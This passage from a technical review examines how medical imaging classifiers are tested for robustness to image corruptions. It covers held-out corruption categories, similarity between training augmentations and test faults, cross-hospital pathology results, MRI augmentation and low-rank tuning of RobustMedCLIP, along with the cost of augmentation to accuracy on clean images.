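To get the held-out result, the researchers removed one category of corruption at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. This reduced the gain from 9.2 points to 4.0. The gain fell from 9.3 to 0.9 on tissue microscopy, where nearly all of the improvement depended on training with the tested category, but only from 12.7 to 8.5 on breast ultrasound. Some of the reduction may come from training on fewer corruptions. For example, removing the colour category from tissue microscopy leaves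 four of the eight corruptions.

With categories held out, Di Salvo and colleagues' method performs about as well as RandAugment, although they conclude that it still outperforms the standard methods. The held-out version does better on five datasets, worse on six and equally well on one. Nearly all of its 0.1-point lead comes from the larger chest X-ray dataset, and without that dataset both methods gain 4.0 points. A signed-rank test on the 12 pairs of results gives a p-value of about 0.8, so there is no evidence of a difference.

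The comparison is also unfair in both directions. RandAugment changes brightness and contrast, so the network that used it had trained on much of the colour category, while the held-out version had not. But the categories overlap, which helps the held-out version. For X-ray and CT, gamma correction counts as task-specific and brightness as colour, so a network tested on one of them has trained on the other. Pixelation counts as digital, although it removes fine detail much as blur does. Separate results for each category would show how much these overlaps matter, but the researchers publish only the overall gains.

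### When a different corruption is similar enough

Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training does not guarantee an independent test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on small colour photographs altered in various ways, but never with motion blur. Geometric alterations helped the networks a lot when they were tested on motion blur, but colour changes did not. The software used to make the geometric alterations sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like motion blur.

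To measure this resemblance, they described each alteration $t$ by its average effect on a network's internal features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$. The distance between a set $A$ of training alterations and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $c$ runs over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the minimum because a training method can help with a corruption even if only a few of its alterations resemble it. Mintun and Kirillov's team compared 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6, so training on similar alterations usually went with fewer errors.

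Mintun and colleagues then built a benchmark from corruptions that are far from the standard ones by this measure. Training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on it, though some still improved on the baseline. The medical studies don't report these distances. Di Salvo and colleagues' held-out test would be stricter if they grouped corruptions by measured similarity, which would probably put gamma correction in the same category as brightness.

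### How many corrupted images does training need?

A model may do well on a corruption even if only a small share of its training images contain it. Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. They trained ten network designs to detect pneumonia and replaced between 20% and 100% of the training images with copies altered by noise, contrast, rotation, tilt or blur. Networks trained with 20% altered images handled the same alteration about as well as those trained with 60% or 100%.

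They also tested combinations of alterations, which the main benchmarks leave out. In training, each of the five alterations affected a separate 10% of the images, and the other half stayed clean. In the test, each alteration had a 50% chance of affecting each image, so test images had 2.5 alterations on average. Training on the altered images lowered error by 9.9 percentage points on the X-rays and 5.2 on a second dataset, of breast ultrasound, compared with training on clean images.

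Training on single faults therefore helped the networks handle combinations of them. But the networks had already seen every fault in those combinations at the same strength, because Chuah and colleagues used one fixed strength each for noise, contrast and blur. The experiment can't show how the networks would handle stronger noise or an unfamiliar fault.

One of their controls does test transfer from a different kind of training. Networks trained on adversarial noise did better than ordinary ones on random noise and contrast changes, but not on rotation, tilt or blur. Combining the two approaches may work better. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined them on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, and report better performance under changed conditions and high accuracy on clean images.

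### Testing on images from other hospitals

A developer can avoid testing on the training corruptions by testing on real images from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues trained a network on lymph node patches from three hospitals and tested it on patches from two others, without adding simulated corruptions to the test images. For training, they used AugMix, a generic method that passes an image through several chains of random operations and blends the results. In their own version, they replaced these operations with the OmniCE corruptions.

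| Accuracy | Fourth hospital (validation set) | Fifth hospital (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 75.3% | 57.2% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 76.9% |
| AugMix with OmniCE corruptions | 94.9% | 92.2% |
| Random changes in the two stains | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| Earlier targeted augmentation, different network | 92.7% | 92.1% |

Huang and colleagues report that OmniCE beats AugMix by 8.3 and 15.3 percentage points in accuracy. At the fifth hospital, the network's errors fell from about 23 per hundred patches to about eight.

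This is better evidence of practical value than a gain on simulated images, but it doesn't show that all 21 corruptions are necessary. Randomly varying the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin gives 91.6% at the fifth hospital with the same network design, only 0.6 points less than OmniCE. Staining probably accounts for much of the difference between the hospitals, in which case simulating cracks and bubbles would have added little. OmniCE leads the stain changes by much more at the fourth hospital, 6.9 points. But that hospital supplied the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether they used it that way. Repeating the experiment with only the staining corruptions would show what the others contribute.

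Generic augmentation can also help with real differences between datasets. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, trained networks to outline structures in heart and prostate MRI. They started from the usual augmentations of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, then added MixUp and a method called Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation, which adds a wave pattern of random frequency to the image. For MixUp they blended the masks in the same proportion as the images:

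$$x_{\text{mix}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two scans, $y_i$ and $y_j$ their masks, and $\lambda$ a random number between 0 and 1. The result looks like no real patient. The simulated test applied 14 transformations at five levels, with settings based on advice from experienced MRI technicians.

| Dice | Heart, usual augmentations | Heart, both methods added | Prostate, usual augmentations | Prostate, both methods added |
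|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| Simulated faults | 0.801 | 0.862 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| Separate real dataset | 0.870 | 0.880 | 0.705 | 0.732 |

The gain on heart scans is six times as large for simulated faults as for the separate dataset. But that dataset left little room for improvement, since even a network trained on the same collection scored only 0.882. For prostate scans, a network trained the same way scored 0.826, and the two added methods closed only about a fifth of the gap to that score.

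Some of the test transformations also appeared in training, although Vaish and colleagues write that none did. The usual nnU-Net augmentations include rotation, scaling, blur and contrast changes, which are also in the test. The added wave patterns closely resemble spike noise, a test fault in which a burst of radio interference corrupts a point in the scanner's raw signal and leaves stripes across the image. The comparison between columns is still fair for rotation and blur, because every network in the table was trained on them. Scores also improved for all 14 transformations, including several, such as ghosting, that do not look much like either added method.

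### Adapting a model with a few clean images

Imam and colleagues obey the rule against training on test corruptions by using only clean images. Their tuned model, RobustMedCLIP, starts from BiomedCLIP and changes only the network that reads the image. It uses low-rank adaptation on the attention layers, which compare parts of the image with one another. Each layer has three large weight matrices for this. Training adds a small correction to each matrix $W$:

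$$W' = W + AB,$$

where $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $A$ has $d$ rows and 16 columns, and $B$ has 16 rows and $d$ columns. For $d=768$, the usual width of this type of network, the correction has 24,576 adjustable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. In total, training adjusts about 1% of the model's 87 million parameters.

The model turns the similarity $S_c$ between an image and each label into a probability,

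$$p_c=\frac{e^{S_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the closest label. Training then raises the probability of the correct label. Imam and colleagues varied the share of the training images they used. These are the accuracies on blood cells, averaged over the seven corruptions:

| Training images used | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
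| None (BiomedCLIP) | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% |
| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% |

Accuracy on corrupted images improves a lot, but accuracy on clean images improves far more. The gap between them grows from 15 points after tuning on 1% of the images to 37 points after tuning on 10%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to recognise blood cells, which BiomedCLIP could not do at all. Imam and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to their adaptation directly counteracting the corruptions. To support this, they would need to compare it with another way of tuning the same model on the same images, such as adjusting all the weights.

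They also suggest that training on varied modalities matters more than training on many images. The experiment doesn't test this, because it varies the number of images but doesn't compare tuning on one modality with tuning on several.

### The cost on clean images

Di Salvo and colleagues do not report clean AUC for their augmentation experiment, an important omission because their method alters at least six of every seven images fed to the network. Chuah and colleagues found no noticeable loss on clean X-rays when 20% of the training images were altered. Error rose by less than three percentage points except in some networks trained with 80% or 100% altered images. MedMNIST-C's augmentation may be gentler than its high proportion of altered images suggests, since many alterations are mild and the network trains on each image repeatedly, sometimes without corruption.

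For segmentation, how much performance on clean images drops depends on which parts of the model can change during training. RobustMedSAM, which matched Segment Anything on clean images, kept its image encoder fixed. Li and colleagues also tried a variant that allowed limited changes to the encoder. Its Dice on corrupted images stayed about the same, at 0.710, but its Dice on clean images fell from 0.620 to 0.470. Li and colleagues recommend leaving the encoder fixed unless the images are persistently degraded.

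Keeping naturally flawed images in the training set may do little harm to performance on clean images. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell lung cancer from normal tissue, either including or excluding image patches with visible faults. Excluding every patch with a detected fault removed about 43% of the available patches. When they matched the training sets for size and number of patches from each patient, the networks differed only slightly. The main test used patches without detected faults, so it does not show whether training on flawed images improves performance on them.

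Whether augmentation is worth a loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how common corrupted images are. If it lowers error on corrupted images by ten percentage points and raises it on clean ones by one, it reduces total error when more than one image in 11 is corrupted. A hospital with fewer corrupted images would do better with ordinary training, unless errors on those images were especially dangerous.

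### Designs that allow both

A developer who knows that a laboratory's slides often have bubbles should train the model on images with bubbles. Leaving them out would keep bubbles as an unseen corruption for the benchmark, but patients would be served by a worse model. After this training, the benchmark can still measure how well the model handles bubbles on new images, but not how it would respond to an unforeseen artefact from a future scanner.

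Training on the test corruptions also makes models harder to compare. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RobustMedSAM was the only model in their comparison trained on the medical corruptions. They note that the comparison lacks a control, a version of MedSAM with the same training, which would show how much of the gain comes from RobustMedSAM's design and how much from training on the test corruptions.

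Parreño Centeno's team devised a test for developers who want to train on known types of artefact. They cut real artefacts out of pathology slides and pasted them into half of the training images for a network that separates breast tumour from the surrounding supporting tissue. For the test, they pasted in artefacts from different slides, covering about 5%, 15% or 30% of each image. The test images therefore contained the same types of artefact as the training images, such as bubbles and folds, but not the same individual examples.

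Pasting alone could have taught the network to ignore foreign patches, so Parreño Centeno and colleagues included two controls. In one, they filled shapes sampled from the same artefacts with the image's average colour and some noise. In the other, they pasted in clean tissue. Training on real artefacts gave better Dice scores than either control at the highest coverage, in an analysis of images that already contained some artefacts. The clean-tissue control is the weaker of the two because its pieces were smaller and came from a smaller collection. The test images are also partly artificial, since a pasted fold doesn't pull on the tissue around it.

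Estimating how a model would respond to unforeseen faults requires a separate test. A developer could train the model meant for release on every known corruption, and also train several copies that each leave out one group of similar corruptions. The released model's score would measure its performance on known faults, and each copy's score on its missing group would indicate how the released model might perform on a new one. For MedMNIST-C, this would take up to five extra training runs per dataset, which is easy with a ResNet18.

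A developer who builds on a large pretrained model may not know which corruptions were in its training data, and retraining it from scratch would be too expensive. In that case, real faulty images collected after that training ended would be a safer test than any published list of corruptions.
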